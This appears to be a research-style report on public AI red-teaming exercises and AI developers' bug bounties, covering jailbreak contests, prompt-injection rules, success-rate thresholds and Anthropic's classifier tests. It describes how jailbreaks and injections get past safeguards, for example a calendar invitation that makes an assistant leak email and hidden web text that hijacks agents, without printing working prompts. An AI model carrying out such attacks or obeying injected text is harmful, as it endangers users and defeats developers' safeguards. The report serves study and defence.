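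Cattell and colleagues had wanted a separate panel to settle disputes between testers and developers. At DEF CON the developer's side settled them, although volunteers helped testers argue their case. McGregor and colleagues say the testers found jailbreaks that the safety program had not accounted for, and that future versions of both systems would benefit. They published the changes to the model card, which is more than outsiders usually get, but these changes are weaker evidence of safety than a retest of a repaired model would be.

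### Tests backed by governments

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sponsored the 2023 challenge, according to the organisers' transparency report. In late 2024 Humane Intelligence worked with public agencies on three more exercises. In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) present these exercises as a model for other countries. They argue that developers' own teams are too uniform and tend to look for harms the developer has already defined. Several co-authors worked for Humane Intelligence and one worked for Singapore's regulator, so they were partly assessing their own work.

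The exercise for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. Testing took place online in September and October. NIST used harmless tasks as stand-ins for serious ones. Getting a television guide to reveal plot twists represented extracting private or dangerous information, getting a travel assistant to invent landmarks represented confident falsehoods, and getting a meal planner to ignore allergies represented the risks of AI that adapts to its user. Harmless tasks make testing safe and let people without special knowledge see whether they have succeeded. But a chatbot that reveals plot twists may still refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, because developers put more effort into preventing that.

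The 30 highest scorers were invited to a second exercise in October, at the CAMLIS security conference in Arlington, Virginia. They attacked systems from four developers, including one that generated video avatars, according to a participant's blog post, *Red Teaming 2*. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that the testers found 139 new ways to get past the systems' safeguards. NIST never published the results, reportedly for political reasons. The same participant wrote in *unofficial publication* (2025) that the testers had documented the vulnerabilities in a report, and noted that the date was January 2025, the month the US administration changed. Kennedy and colleagues call the results "scientifically significant" but give no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how serious the 139 findings were or whether the developers acted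 on them.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published more about its exercise, held in November and December 2024. It brought together 54 specialists in subjects such as linguistics and sociology from nine Asian countries, and recruited more than 300 other people to take part online. They tested four models for cultural stereotypes in English and in local languages. Before the test, the specialists from each country agreed on which biases mattered most there. India's group added caste and South Korea's added physical appearance, neither of which was on IMDA's shared list.

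IMDA told the testers to behave like ordinary users, and they still collected 1,335 biased answers in half a day, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*. Flattering questions worked especially well. For example, a model asked which South Korean province has the prettiest people might name one. About 86% of the biased answers each took only one prompt, and 69% were in local languages. The 86% figure is partly due to the scoring rules, which rewarded single prompts because IMDA wanted to build automated tests from them later. Testers' fluency affected the share in local languages. IMDA treats the results as indicative.

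In January 2026, a second challenge tested whether AI apps leak data. IMDA's partner institutes in 14 countries nominated the 80-plus testers, so this was external rather than public red teaming. Each person had three hours to extract hidden passwords from seven simulated apps in English and the same seven in a local language. Everyone extracted at least one password in each language, but only six people extracted all of them.

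In IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026), attacks that exploited the way a model splits text into pieces succeeded in 22% of attempts in English and 53% in local languages. Attacks that appealed to manners, authority or local custom succeeded more often in English (38%) than in local languages (26%), so developers can't assume that models are more vulnerable to every kind of attack in local languages. Vietnamese testers who solved the easy tasks quickly also found that their methods worked less well in other languages, which suggests that each language needs its own testing.

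### Did experts find more than the public?

None of these events set experts and lay people the same task on the same system and compared the results. NIST came closest. It had volunteers try to break the apps, had ordinary users use them normally, and ran a short list of scripted questions. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues) reports that five organisations submitted seven apps. NIST (2025) gives example scores for three of the apps, on a scale from 0 to 10 where higher scores mean more risk. The scores are based on whether trained reviewers thought an app had broken its rules.

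| App | Scripted questions | Volunteers trying to break it | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | 3.00 | 3.87 | 3.42 |
| Television guide | 5.00 | 5.40 | 3.26 |
| Meal planner | 5.33 | 4.24 | 2.50 |

The volunteers' conversations scored higher than the ordinary users' for all three apps, though only slightly for the travel assistant. This is weak evidence about the effect of expertise, because NIST had told the volunteers to attack the apps and the ordinary users to plan a trip or a meal. The ordinary users' results do show that a person can run into a failure without looking for one. For the meal planner, eight scripted questions produced a higher score than either group of people. Before NIST calibrated the ratings, reviewers answered "unable to determine" in 111 of the 741 cases where they considered whether an app had broken a rule.

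Skill at attacking helped in some of the contests, as the winners' 81% acceptance rate at DEF CON suggests. But knowledge of the harm often mattered more. Security specialists at the 2024 event mostly attacked the safeguards, while someone with a policy background found the legal advice problem. In Singapore, the testers who noticed a slight against a particular region or caste knew the country concerned. The public events produced nothing comparable to the nerve agent that a chemist got GPT-4 to propose. Their organisers had mostly chosen tasks that a non-specialist could judge. McGregor and colleagues wrote that they managed to judge everything partly because the hackers had similar backgrounds.

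A short event can show that a failure exists and how little effort it takes to trigger. It is much less useful for measuring how often the failure happens in normal use, because contestants choose their targets to score points. It can also miss failures that take days to find. At the 2024 event, testers spent much of the first day learning what a good report looked like. IMDA found that the same prompt could leak data on one attempt but not the next, so a tester with three hours may give up on an attack that would have worked later.

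It is even harder to learn whether anything improved afterwards. For *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public events. They asked whether the public is "an object being secured, or a resource being used". The answer depends largely on what developers do with the findings. To measure improvement, an organiser would have to bring testers back to repeat the same task on the same system after the developer had tried to fix it. Singapore held a second challenge, but it tested for data leaks instead of bias, so it could not show whether the models had become less biased.

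## What do AI companies' bug bounties pay for?

OpenAI opened its first bug bounty, run by Bugcrowd, on 11 April 2023, less than five months after releasing ChatGPT. The program excluded the language model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI (2023) offered $200 for a minor finding and up to $20,000 for an exceptional one. *OpenAI will pay you to join its ‘bug bounty program’* (Pringle, 2023) lists where testers could look for security flaws: the company's logins, its payment system, the plug-ins it had written and the API that connects other companies' software to its models.

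As of July 2024, OpenAI's bug bounty page introduced its exclusions with the words "STOP. READ THIS. DO NOT SKIM OVER IT." OpenAI would not pay for jailbreaks, or for getting the model to say bad things, explain how to do them or write malicious code. It also would not pay for hallucinations, the false statements that a model presents as fact. A tester hoping to find a secret can easily mistake one the model made up for a real one.

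OpenAI said it did not pay for reports of model safety problems because they are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. It asked people to report them through a separate form so its researchers could use them to improve the model, and it extended its safe harbor to that work. It made two exceptions. OpenAI could reward a report about the model's answers if the problem also had a security impact that the company could verify directly, and in "very limited cases" it might reward academic research on model safety.

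This is a good reason to send the reports to a different team, because a security engineer can repair a login page but can't retrain a model. It is a weaker reason to pay nothing for them. The 2020 proposal for bias and safety bounties, which OpenAI staff co-wrote, suggested sometimes paying for flaws that a company could not readily fix.

Cost may have mattered too, though OpenAI did not mention it. Almost anyone can attempt a jailbreak by typing. Graders accepted 2,702 submissions at DEF CON that August, which would have cost about $540,000 at OpenAI's minimum reward of $200 each.

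The software bounty was much cheaper. Pringle reported that within a day it had paid for 14 vulnerabilities at an average of $1,287.50, but one payment of $6,500 made up more than a third of the total and most were between $200 and $300. The Record's *ChatGPT's maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs* reported that by mid-June more than 4,500 people had signed up and OpenAI had accepted 50 vulnerabilities at an average of about $786. That comes to roughly $39,000. Casey Ellis of Bugcrowd told The Record that the first response had been "noisy", with many beginners, and that a young company like OpenAI had few systems exposed to the internet compared with an old carmaker, for example. OpenAI published nothing about the individual vulnerabilities, so outsiders could not judge how serious they were.

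### A promise to the White House

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the White House. One was to encourage outsiders to find and report weaknesses in AI systems after release. A company could do this by offering bounties, contests or prizes for weaknesses such as unsafe behaviour. It could instead add its AI systems to a bounty it already ran, and so meet the commitment without paying for jailbreaks.

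Microsoft opened a bounty for its AI-powered Bing search that October, and Google extended its own bounty to generative AI later in the month. Both went further than OpenAI by accepting reports of some flaws in the models themselves. According to Piao and colleagues, they were the first vendors to say they would accept reports of model extraction, which means copying or stealing a model. Academics had published the first attack of this kind in 2016. Google explained that models "often include sensitive intellectual property", so extraction could seriously harm the company itself.

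### The rules of 264 vendors

Piao and colleagues studied how 264 vendors across the industry treated such reports. They chose the companies from nine product lists kept by Gartner, a market research firm, because many companies that advertise AI use very little of it. The sample includes developers of the largest models and makers of coding assistants and data analysis tools. For each vendor, the researchers searched bounty platforms, search engines, the company's site and security.txt, a standard file that tells people where to report a vulnerability. They sorted every passage about AI by topic and used archived pages to trace how the rules had changed since 2018. Two researchers independently sorted the same 100 passages and agreed closely (kappa = 0.82).

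Of the 264 vendors, 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities of any kind. Another 40% ran a bounty, 16% had a disclosure policy without rewards, and 8% gave little more than a contact address. Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their rules. Among companies that supply the underlying models, 48% mentioned AI and only 8% had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of data science platforms.

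The study's figures on which flaws vendors accept come from much smaller groups. Each percentage below is a share of the policy mentions of that flaw, so it excludes vendors whose rules don't mention the flaw.

| Type of flaw | Mentions accepting it | Mentions excluding it | Share accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching data without permission | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning (corrupting what a model learns from) | 6 | 1 | 86% |
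| Adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause a mistake) | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The paper's introduction gives the acceptance rate for hallucination as 17%, but one acceptance in seven mentions is 14%. More importantly, the 71% rate for prompt injection represents only ten acceptances, which doesn't show broad agreement among vendors. At most ten of the 264 vendors, fewer than 4%, had said in writing that they would accept such a report. Others might accept one under their general rules, as Cursor did, but testers can't know this in advance.

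Only two vendors turned reports away for OpenAI's original reason, that the flaw could not be patched. Eight wanted a clearer impact, seven said the product was behaving as expected, five said testers could not reproduce the behaviour reliably, and four considered the risk low. GitHub, for example, accepted a low risk as a trade-off between security and usability. Several of these objections would remain even if developers could repair models as easily as software.

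Only 33 bounty programs published how much they would pay for AI flaws. Twenty used the same scale as for other vulnerabilities, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. No vendor's top reward for an AI flaw exceeded its top reward for a conventional one.

### Supportive, silent and restrictive vendors

Piao and colleagues sorted all 264 vendors into three profiles. They called 46 (17%) proactive because these vendors told testers what to do with an AI flaw. Nine of the 46 actively encouraged reports, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic. Skyscanner, a travel search company, gave testers an example query for finding bias. Another 29, such as Apple and Amazon, added AI products or flaws to their existing lists with little explanation. The other eight, including OpenAI, sent AI reports to an unpaid channel.

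The largest profile comprised 115 vendors (44%) that took vulnerability reports but had written nothing about AI. For 49 of them, a bounty platform's own reporting form included AI flaws as a category, so a tester could report an AI flaw without knowing whether the vendor would accept it.

The study classed the remaining 103 vendors (39%) as "restrictive", a misleading label for most of them, since 96 had no reporting channel and only seven had explicitly refused AI reports. One of the seven, the bank Nubank, described its refusal as temporary. The study's figures are also slightly inconsistent, since the 46 proactive vendors and seven refusals make 53 companies that address AI, but the study counts 48.

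Vendors were changing their rules quickly. Tripadvisor was the first in the sample to mention AI, which it excluded in December 2018. Seven companies updated their AI rules in 2023, and at least twenty did in 2024. Piao and colleagues also date a prompt injection note from Asana, a project management software company, to 2020. That date looks doubtful because people began using the term for attacks on language models only in 2022. This doubt weakens the paper's suggestion that vendors reacted faster to prompt injection than to model extraction.

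### What goes wrong in public

Piao and colleagues compared these rules with real failures using the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms from AI. They linked 320 incidents up to the end of 2024 to 47 of the vendors they studied. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the incidents and misinformation another 15%, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about this kind of content. OpenAI, whose rules excluded such problems, accounted for about a quarter of the company references in misinformation incidents.

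The mismatch is real, but the database makes it look larger than it is. Its entries come largely from news coverage and public submissions, which are more likely to report a chatbot that insults someone than a data leak that engineers quietly fixed. Bounties may also have helped keep some leaks out of the news. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least track problems such as offensive answers and share data that would let outside researchers study the harm. They do not argue that vendors should pay for every such answer.

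### What the largest developers pay for

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, compared seven developers' bounties and found that only Anthropic was paying for jailbreaks. The institute listed no bounty for model flaws at xAI or at the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. For OpenAI, it listed only early access for safety researchers, with no announced payments. OpenAI has since changed its rules considerably. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a more recent account of Google's and Anthropic's rules.

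| Company | Rules on flaws in AI systems | As of |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Pays for hijacked agents, harmful actions by agents and leaks of company secrets; pays for jailbreaks only in private programs | 2026 |
| Google | Pays up to $20,000 for rogue actions, leaks of users' data and theft of a complete model, among others; excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations | 2026 |
| Microsoft | Rates AI flaws on their own severity table; accepts inputs that reliably produce a highly unexpected output | 2025 |
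| Anthropic | Pays for universal jailbreaks by application or invitation; runs a separate security bounty | 2026 |
| Meta | Pays for privacy and security flaws, such as extracting training data | 2025 |
| xAI | No bounty for model flaws | July 2025 |

Anthropic took almost the opposite approach to OpenAI's original one. It recruited testers to find jailbreaks in 2024, but didn't open its bounty for conventional security vulnerabilities to the public until May 2026, on HackerOne. OpenAI now also has an invitation-only jailbreak bounty, limited to biology, and raised its top reward to $50,000 in 2026.

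In their public bounties, OpenAI and Google mostly pay when an attacker can hurt another user or the company. Google will pay for a report of a calendar invitation that makes your AI assistant leak your email, but not for a report that you talked the same assistant into explaining something dangerous. Piao and colleagues quote Google's argument that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". That is true of a rude poem but false of instructions for a weapon, because the victims may never have used the product.

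The distinction does make a public bounty manageable, because a stolen email is easy to recognise. Judging weapon instructions takes an expert, and publishing the test questions would itself be risky. This helps explain why the two companies that pay for dangerous jailbreaks choose who may look for them.

### OpenAI's safety bounty

On 25 March 2026, OpenAI launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for abuse and safety risks that do not count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). Most of it concerns agents, which are AI systems that act for a user by browsing the web, writing code or operating other apps. OpenAI pays for reports of prompt injections that make someone's agent leak information or do harm. It also pays for reports of agents performing forbidden actions at scale on OpenAI's website, answers that reveal proprietary information about its models' reasoning, and ways around account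 bans.

OpenAI kept most of the reasoning behind its 2023 rules, even though the program looks like a reversal of them. A report must describe a design or implementation error that an attacker could use to cause material harm, and it must include clear steps for fixing it. "The goal of this program is to reward for bug fixes", OpenAI wrote in rules quoted by ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*. Jailbreaks remain out of scope. The company will consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a discrete fix.

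OpenAI's bounty for abuse and safety risks pays up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. Its security bounty offered up to $100,000 at the time. Staff from both programs sort the reports and can move them from one program to the other. The choice of program could matter a great deal to a tester whose prompt injection exposes a customer's files, because the attack may look like either a safety problem in the agent or a security breach of the account.

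### Must an attack work half the time?

OpenAI's bounty requires a prompt injection to succeed at least 50% of the time. An attacker who can try repeatedly doesn't need that much reliability. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. An injection that works 10% of the time therefore has about a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in seven attempts, and about an 88% chance in 20.

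Attackers can also target many victims at once. Text hidden on a popular web page might reach thousands of agents, and the ones that ignore it don't add to the attacker's work.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 20 attempts | Expected hijacks among 10,000 agents | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of seeing it work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Over 99.99% | 5,000 | 5 |
| 10% | 88% | 1,000 | 29 |
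| 1% | 18% | 100 | 299 |

Real attempts may not be independent. An injection might always work on agents with a certain setting and never on the rest, so repeating it against one person whose agent lacks that setting would achieve nothing. But if it works on 10% of the agents that read the page, the attacker can still expect 1,000 hijacks from 10,000 agents.

The last column of the table shows the best reason for OpenAI's rule. The company has to reproduce the attack, and each attempt may mean setting up test accounts and waiting for an agent to finish a long task. Five runs will usually be enough for a flaw that works half the time, but a flaw that works one time in ten may take 29. Less reliable attacks also make it harder to check a fix. If the fix has changed nothing, an attack that works half the time has a 0.1% chance of failing ten times in a row, but one that works one time in ten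 has a 35% chance.

A strict rule also excludes random mistakes. Suppose an agent randomly makes a certain harmful mistake in 1% of its runs. A tester who runs it 300 times has about a 95% chance of recording the mistake at least once, and could submit the recording as an attack. With thousands of people signed up, a company that paid for single recordings would soon be paying for such mistakes.

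These are reasons to demand good evidence, which a tester can supply even for an attack that works only some of the time. If the attack hijacks an agent in 10 of 100 recorded runs, its true success rate is roughly 6% to 17%, with 95% confidence. If the same agent never misbehaves in 100 runs without the planted text, chance can't reasonably explain the hijacks. Cattell and colleagues also argue that reports about models should meet a statistical standard. The tester could also submit a script that repeats the attack automatically, which would save OpenAI's staff much of the work.

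A fixed threshold has its own problems. If OpenAI reduced an attack's success rate from 60% to 40%, the attack would drop out of scope but still be very dangerous. The launch announcement also doesn't specify how many attempts are used to measure the success rate. In ten runs, an attack that works exactly half the time has about a 38% chance of succeeding fewer than five times, so an honest tester could fail the check by bad luck.

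The 50% threshold in the announcement may be less strict in practice. The forum post quotes program rules under which OpenAI will "accept partial or probabilistic exploits if the result is still high impact", provided the tester shows that the result was not a one-off. That is a better standard. But according to the post, OpenAI does not disclose which reports it has accepted or rejected, and why, so testers can't tell which standard its staff apply. The post argues for a drastically lower threshold, perhaps a single success, because terrorists need only one working jailbreak. That example doesn't fit, since OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from the program however well they work. The argument is stronger for an agent that can empty a bank account in one run.

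### What OpenAI has paid

The safety bounty has paid very little so far. A few days after the launch, Bugcrowd's page showed two rewards averaging $500, according to Quinn in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*. The forum post, which appears to date from a few months later, lists six rewards in total, with an average of $250 over the previous three months. Since $250 was the minimum, every reward in those months must have been $250. If the first two rewards came to $1,000 and the other four were $250 each, the program had paid about $2,000 in all.

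These later figures come only from the forum post, which dates the program's start to July 2025, eight months before OpenAI announced it. A private trial could explain the discrepancy, but neither the post nor the announcement mentions one. The small number of rewards is hard to interpret. The post's author thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems were already mostly robust, but also suggests that few people may have known about the program or that OpenAI may have been reluctant to pay. Knowing how many reports were rejected would help distinguish these explanations.

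OpenAI's older security bounty had rewarded 112 vulnerabilities by about August 2024, at an average of $503.76, according to Techopedia's *Can Bug Bounties Fix GenAI’s Security Problems?*. By March 2026 the total was 409, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. The pace rose from about four rewards a month between June 2023 and August 2024 to about 16 a month afterwards. OpenAI had released many more products by then, which gave testers more to attack, so the increase does not mean its software was getting worse.

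Higher maximum rewards had little visible effect on the typical payment. In March 2025 OpenAI raised its top reward from $20,000 to $100,000, as SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities* reported. A year later, Quinn found that the average payment over the previous three months was $590.95. Most bounty hunters find minor flaws, so a company can advertise a very large reward and rarely have to pay it.

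Even serious findings could earn modest sums. In September 2026, three researchers described how they had combined two flaws to get into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and an internal code repository. They spent just under $3,000 on Anthropic's Claude models to do it. OpenAI paid them $6,500, according to Kanchwala's *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems*. After the cost of the models, each researcher was left with a little over $1,000. A criminal or a rival might have valued the same access far more highly.

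OpenAI raised its security rewards again in early November. The midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical vulnerabilities more than quadrupled on average, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). A critical vulnerability in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000. The maximum base reward for exceptional findings stayed at $100,000, but bonuses can bring the total to $172,000. Testers earn bonuses for well-documented reports and, through a five-tier loyalty scheme, for a record of earlier work.

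The higher midpoints will probably matter to more testers than the headline figure. OpenAI also promised to top up rewards from the previous 30 days, a period that began after the September break-in. Because the increases apply to the security bounty, a tester's pay for some attacks on agents may now depend even more on which of OpenAI's two teams takes the report.

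## How do bounties for universal jailbreaks work?

Ordinary jailbreaks are easy to find. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with a new kind of safety training, several groups of researchers reported that they had jailbroken it, according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*. But a jailbreak that isn't universal works for only one or a few prompts, as the US security think tank CNAS (2026) points out, so it is of limited use to someone with a long list of questions.

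Anthropic and OpenAI pay most for universal jailbreaks in the few fields where the answers could help someone kill large numbers of people. Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives three conditions for an AI system to turn an amateur into a serious threat: it must answer the vast majority of the questions that come up, its answers must be specific and detailed, and they must be reliably accurate, because an amateur can't check them. Anthropic's advisers on biological weapons expected an amateur's project to take weeks or months and dozens of questions. The company's safeguards are therefore not designed to block every widely available fact, such as the formula of a known nerve agent, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

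Sharma and colleagues illustrate the argument by treating a weapons project as a chain of steps. They assume an attacker without a universal jailbreak has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, a figure based on their most successful tester. If every step needs a detailed answer and the steps are independent, the attacker has a 0.6% chance of completing ten steps and about a 0.004% chance of completing twenty. A universal jailbreak removes this protection because the same method works at every step.

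In practice, the steps are not independent, and an attacker who fails to get one answer from the model might find it in a library. Someone might also get a usable plan from a single short conversation. Anthropic considers that less likely and admits that its safeguards protect against it less well.

### From application to repair

Both companies choose who may take part. Anthropic looked at applicants' available time, red-teaming experience and ethical judgment. Those it accepts join through HackerOne, sign a non-disclosure agreement and get free access to a copy of the latest model and its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. The program is thus a form of external red teaming, except that testers earn money only for results.

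Anthropic then gives the testers a fixed set of questions that its safeguard classifiers should block, currently eight about biology. Testers must keep the questions secret. A fixed set stops them from choosing easy targets, as contestants could at DEF CON, but the result depends heavily on which questions the company picks. In Anthropic's first test, more than 30 reports contained answers to the easiest question, and only four contained answers to the hardest.

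To grade the answers, Anthropic puts the same questions to a model without safety training. An AI system lists the details that recur in that model's answers, and a second one counts how many of them the tester obtained. An answer normally passes if it scores at least half as much as the one from the model without safety training. Anthropic therefore doesn't need an expert to read every answer, but Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the grader did not reliably distinguish harmless background knowledge from practical help. The best testers in the first test mostly exploited this weakness, either by rewording questions until they sounded innocent or by obtaining answers so long that they gained points from their length.

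Rewards rise with the number of questions answered, so a tester can earn something for a jailbreak that isn't universal. Anthropic later raised the reward for universal jailbreaks, cut it for narrower ones and added a 5% bonus for each answer with at least three-quarters as much detail as the unguarded model's.

After a tester reports a jailbreak, Anthropic can have an AI system write many variations of it and train a new classifier to block them. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a trial of this method on about 16,000 prompts from the first test. Training on variations of the earlier half cut the success rate of the later half from 11% to 0.53%. The new classifier took less than an hour to build and one or two hours to evaluate, although releasing it could take days. It also wrongly blocked 21.5% of a set of advanced biology questions, up from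 17.9%.

The later prompts came from the same program, so many of them probably resembled the earlier ones. Anthropic says the method works less well against unfamiliar kinds of attack. A better check is to let people attack the repaired system. Anthropic generally runs a dedicated bounty before significantly changing its classifiers.

### Anthropic's private test

In August 2024, *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* announced a new bounty of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of safeguards that Anthropic had not yet released, in high-risk fields such as weapons and cybersecurity. Anthropic already had an invitation-only bounty for safety problems in its released models. The test that followed the announcement covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

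About 800 people applied, and Anthropic invited 405. It counted 183 of them as active, meaning they sent at least 15 prompts and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. The researchers' best estimate, from usage logs and surveys, was that they spent 4,720 hours on the test over two months, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Testers could submit a jailbreak, learn which of the answers it produced had passed, and usually try once more.

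Testers sent in 113 reports and earned $95,000, including almost $3,000 for answering surveys. No report contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the unguarded model's detail, but nine met that standard for more than six questions. When the researchers required the same level of detail as the unguarded model, no report contained answers to more than five questions, and the most successful tester got answers to six across all their reports.

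One submission in the private test seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic did not count it because a software error had let through up to 128 tokens (short pieces of text) after the classifier flagged an answer. That distinction would not have mattered to an attacker. Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards report recognises jailbreaks caused by such errors as legitimate vulnerabilities, so by that standard the test arguably did find a universal jailbreak.

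The prototype was also far too strict for ordinary use. It refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, and nearly all of those requests must have been harmless. A system that refused everything would be impossible to jailbreak, so a robustness result means little without the refusal rate. Sharma and colleagues later built a version that added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. It blocked more than 95% of automated attacks in testing, compared with 14% for the model alone.

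### The public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to jailbreak a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by classifiers designed to block questions about chemical weapons. Participants had to get the model to answer eight questions in order. On the third day, Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to get answers to all eight and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

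Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of work by 339 people. All 339 got past the safeguards on the first question. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. The team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova used a jailbreak that Anthropic accepted as universal. Another entrant's method was borderline, because it needed substantial changes for some questions and parts of the answer to the last one. The other two used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic paid the four entrants $55,000, including $25,000 in prizes it had not promised.

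The answers were usually less detailed than the unguarded model's, partly because entrants moved on as soon as they passed. The exception was the second question, on which passing answers averaged 4.8 points and the unguarded model's averaged 4.4. The pass mark was 42% of the unguarded model's average score on one question and 91% on another, so "half the detail" only roughly describes the standard in the demonstration.

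Why did the public find a universal jailbreak when the invited testers had not? The number of hours can't explain it, since the private test had probably lasted longer. Several other conditions had changed:

- The demonstration had eight questions about chemical weapons, and the private test had ten on a wider range of weapons.
- Its classifiers were probably less strict. Anthropic had been working to reduce the prototype's refusals, although its account of the demonstration gives no refusal rate for the version the public attacked.
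- An automated grader gave entrants immediate feedback as often as they liked. Each of the winners needed at least 40 rounds of feedback to pass the sixth question. In the private test, most people got one retry.
- The two announced prizes required all eight answers, which gave the leaders a reason to keep going. The private test paid for partial success.

Anthropic did not change these conditions one at a time, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The feedback seems especially important because, as Anthropic pointed out, a real attacker would have to test an answer in a laboratory, while an entrant only had to press a button. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could have investigated people who repeatedly triggered them. The grader made few mistakes, and Anthropic estimated that rerunning it would have changed 0.26% of its decisions.

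The work paid badly for most people. The demonstration paid about $15 for each hour that participants spent on it, and the private test paid about $20. OpenAI had paid most of GPT-4's testers about $100 an hour whether or not they found anything. Anthropic later calculated that a skilled tester who earned $26,000 for a jailbreak that took 50 hours would make $520 an hour, but that figure counts only successful testers.

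### The later rounds

The next round, in May 2025, tested classifiers that Anthropic planned to use with its next major model. Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 and let testers attack the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet until 18 May. Four days later, the company released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against biological weapons and moved the testers to a continuing bounty on that model. It also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people had found on social media or public forums.

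The program has averaged more than 100 active testers a month since then. Its public page lists a maximum of $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, but Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists $45,000, so the company may have changed the amount.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) published results for four successive designs. They counted an attack as a high-risk flaw if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half as much detail as the unguarded model, and as a universal jailbreak only if it got answers to all eight.

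| Design | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Universal jailbreaks | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after an average of 27 hours each | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier that sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty | 0.036% |
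| A check on the model's internal activity, followed by a stronger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | None in 1,736 hours | 0.050% |

The four universal jailbreaks in the first row are easy to overlook because Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, mentions only one for the first generation, apparently the one from the public demonstration. Cunningham and colleagues were testing their own later version of the first-generation design.

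All four designs refused far less than the prototype, so Anthropic had not simply made them stricter. The last one added only about 1% to the computation needed to produce an answer. But the evidence that it was the hardest to break is weaker than it appears from the table. Testers found 14 high-risk flaws in the first and last designs together. If both designs were equally easy to break per attempt, testers would find no more than one of the 14 in the last design about 15% of the time. The evidence that the three newer designs, taken together, were harder to break than the first is stronger. Testers found eight flaws in them in 993,000 attempts. If they were no better than the first, a difference at least that favourable would occur about 4% of the time.

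Those calculations treat every attempt as independent, which is generous because one tester may send thousands of similar prompts. Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards after testing the second design. It gave testers the old questions and grading rubrics for practice and found that this improved their reports. Testers may therefore have been better prepared to attack the newer designs.

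Even a successful jailbreak can make a model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4 using difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one jailbreak and to 32% with the other. The difference worried them because it suggests that a determined attacker could find a jailbreak that reduces accuracy less.

Anthropic fixed jailbreaks more slowly than the trial on old prompts had suggested. It had aimed to strengthen its classifiers within days or weeks of a report. By February 2026 it had fixed every jailbreak found through the bounty or other outside testing except the most recent, but admitted the fixes had taken longer than it had hoped. It knew of no universal jailbreak that had become public since May 2025, though it had expected one to be available on as many as one day in five.

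By then, Anthropic had also scaled back its review of past conversations for signs of jailbreaks, because the findings had not been useful enough. That makes the bounty a more important source of information. But a bounty on a model with safeguards can't reveal where those safeguards are missing. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its biology classifiers had been off for eleven months in its contractors' chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

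### OpenAI's biology bounties

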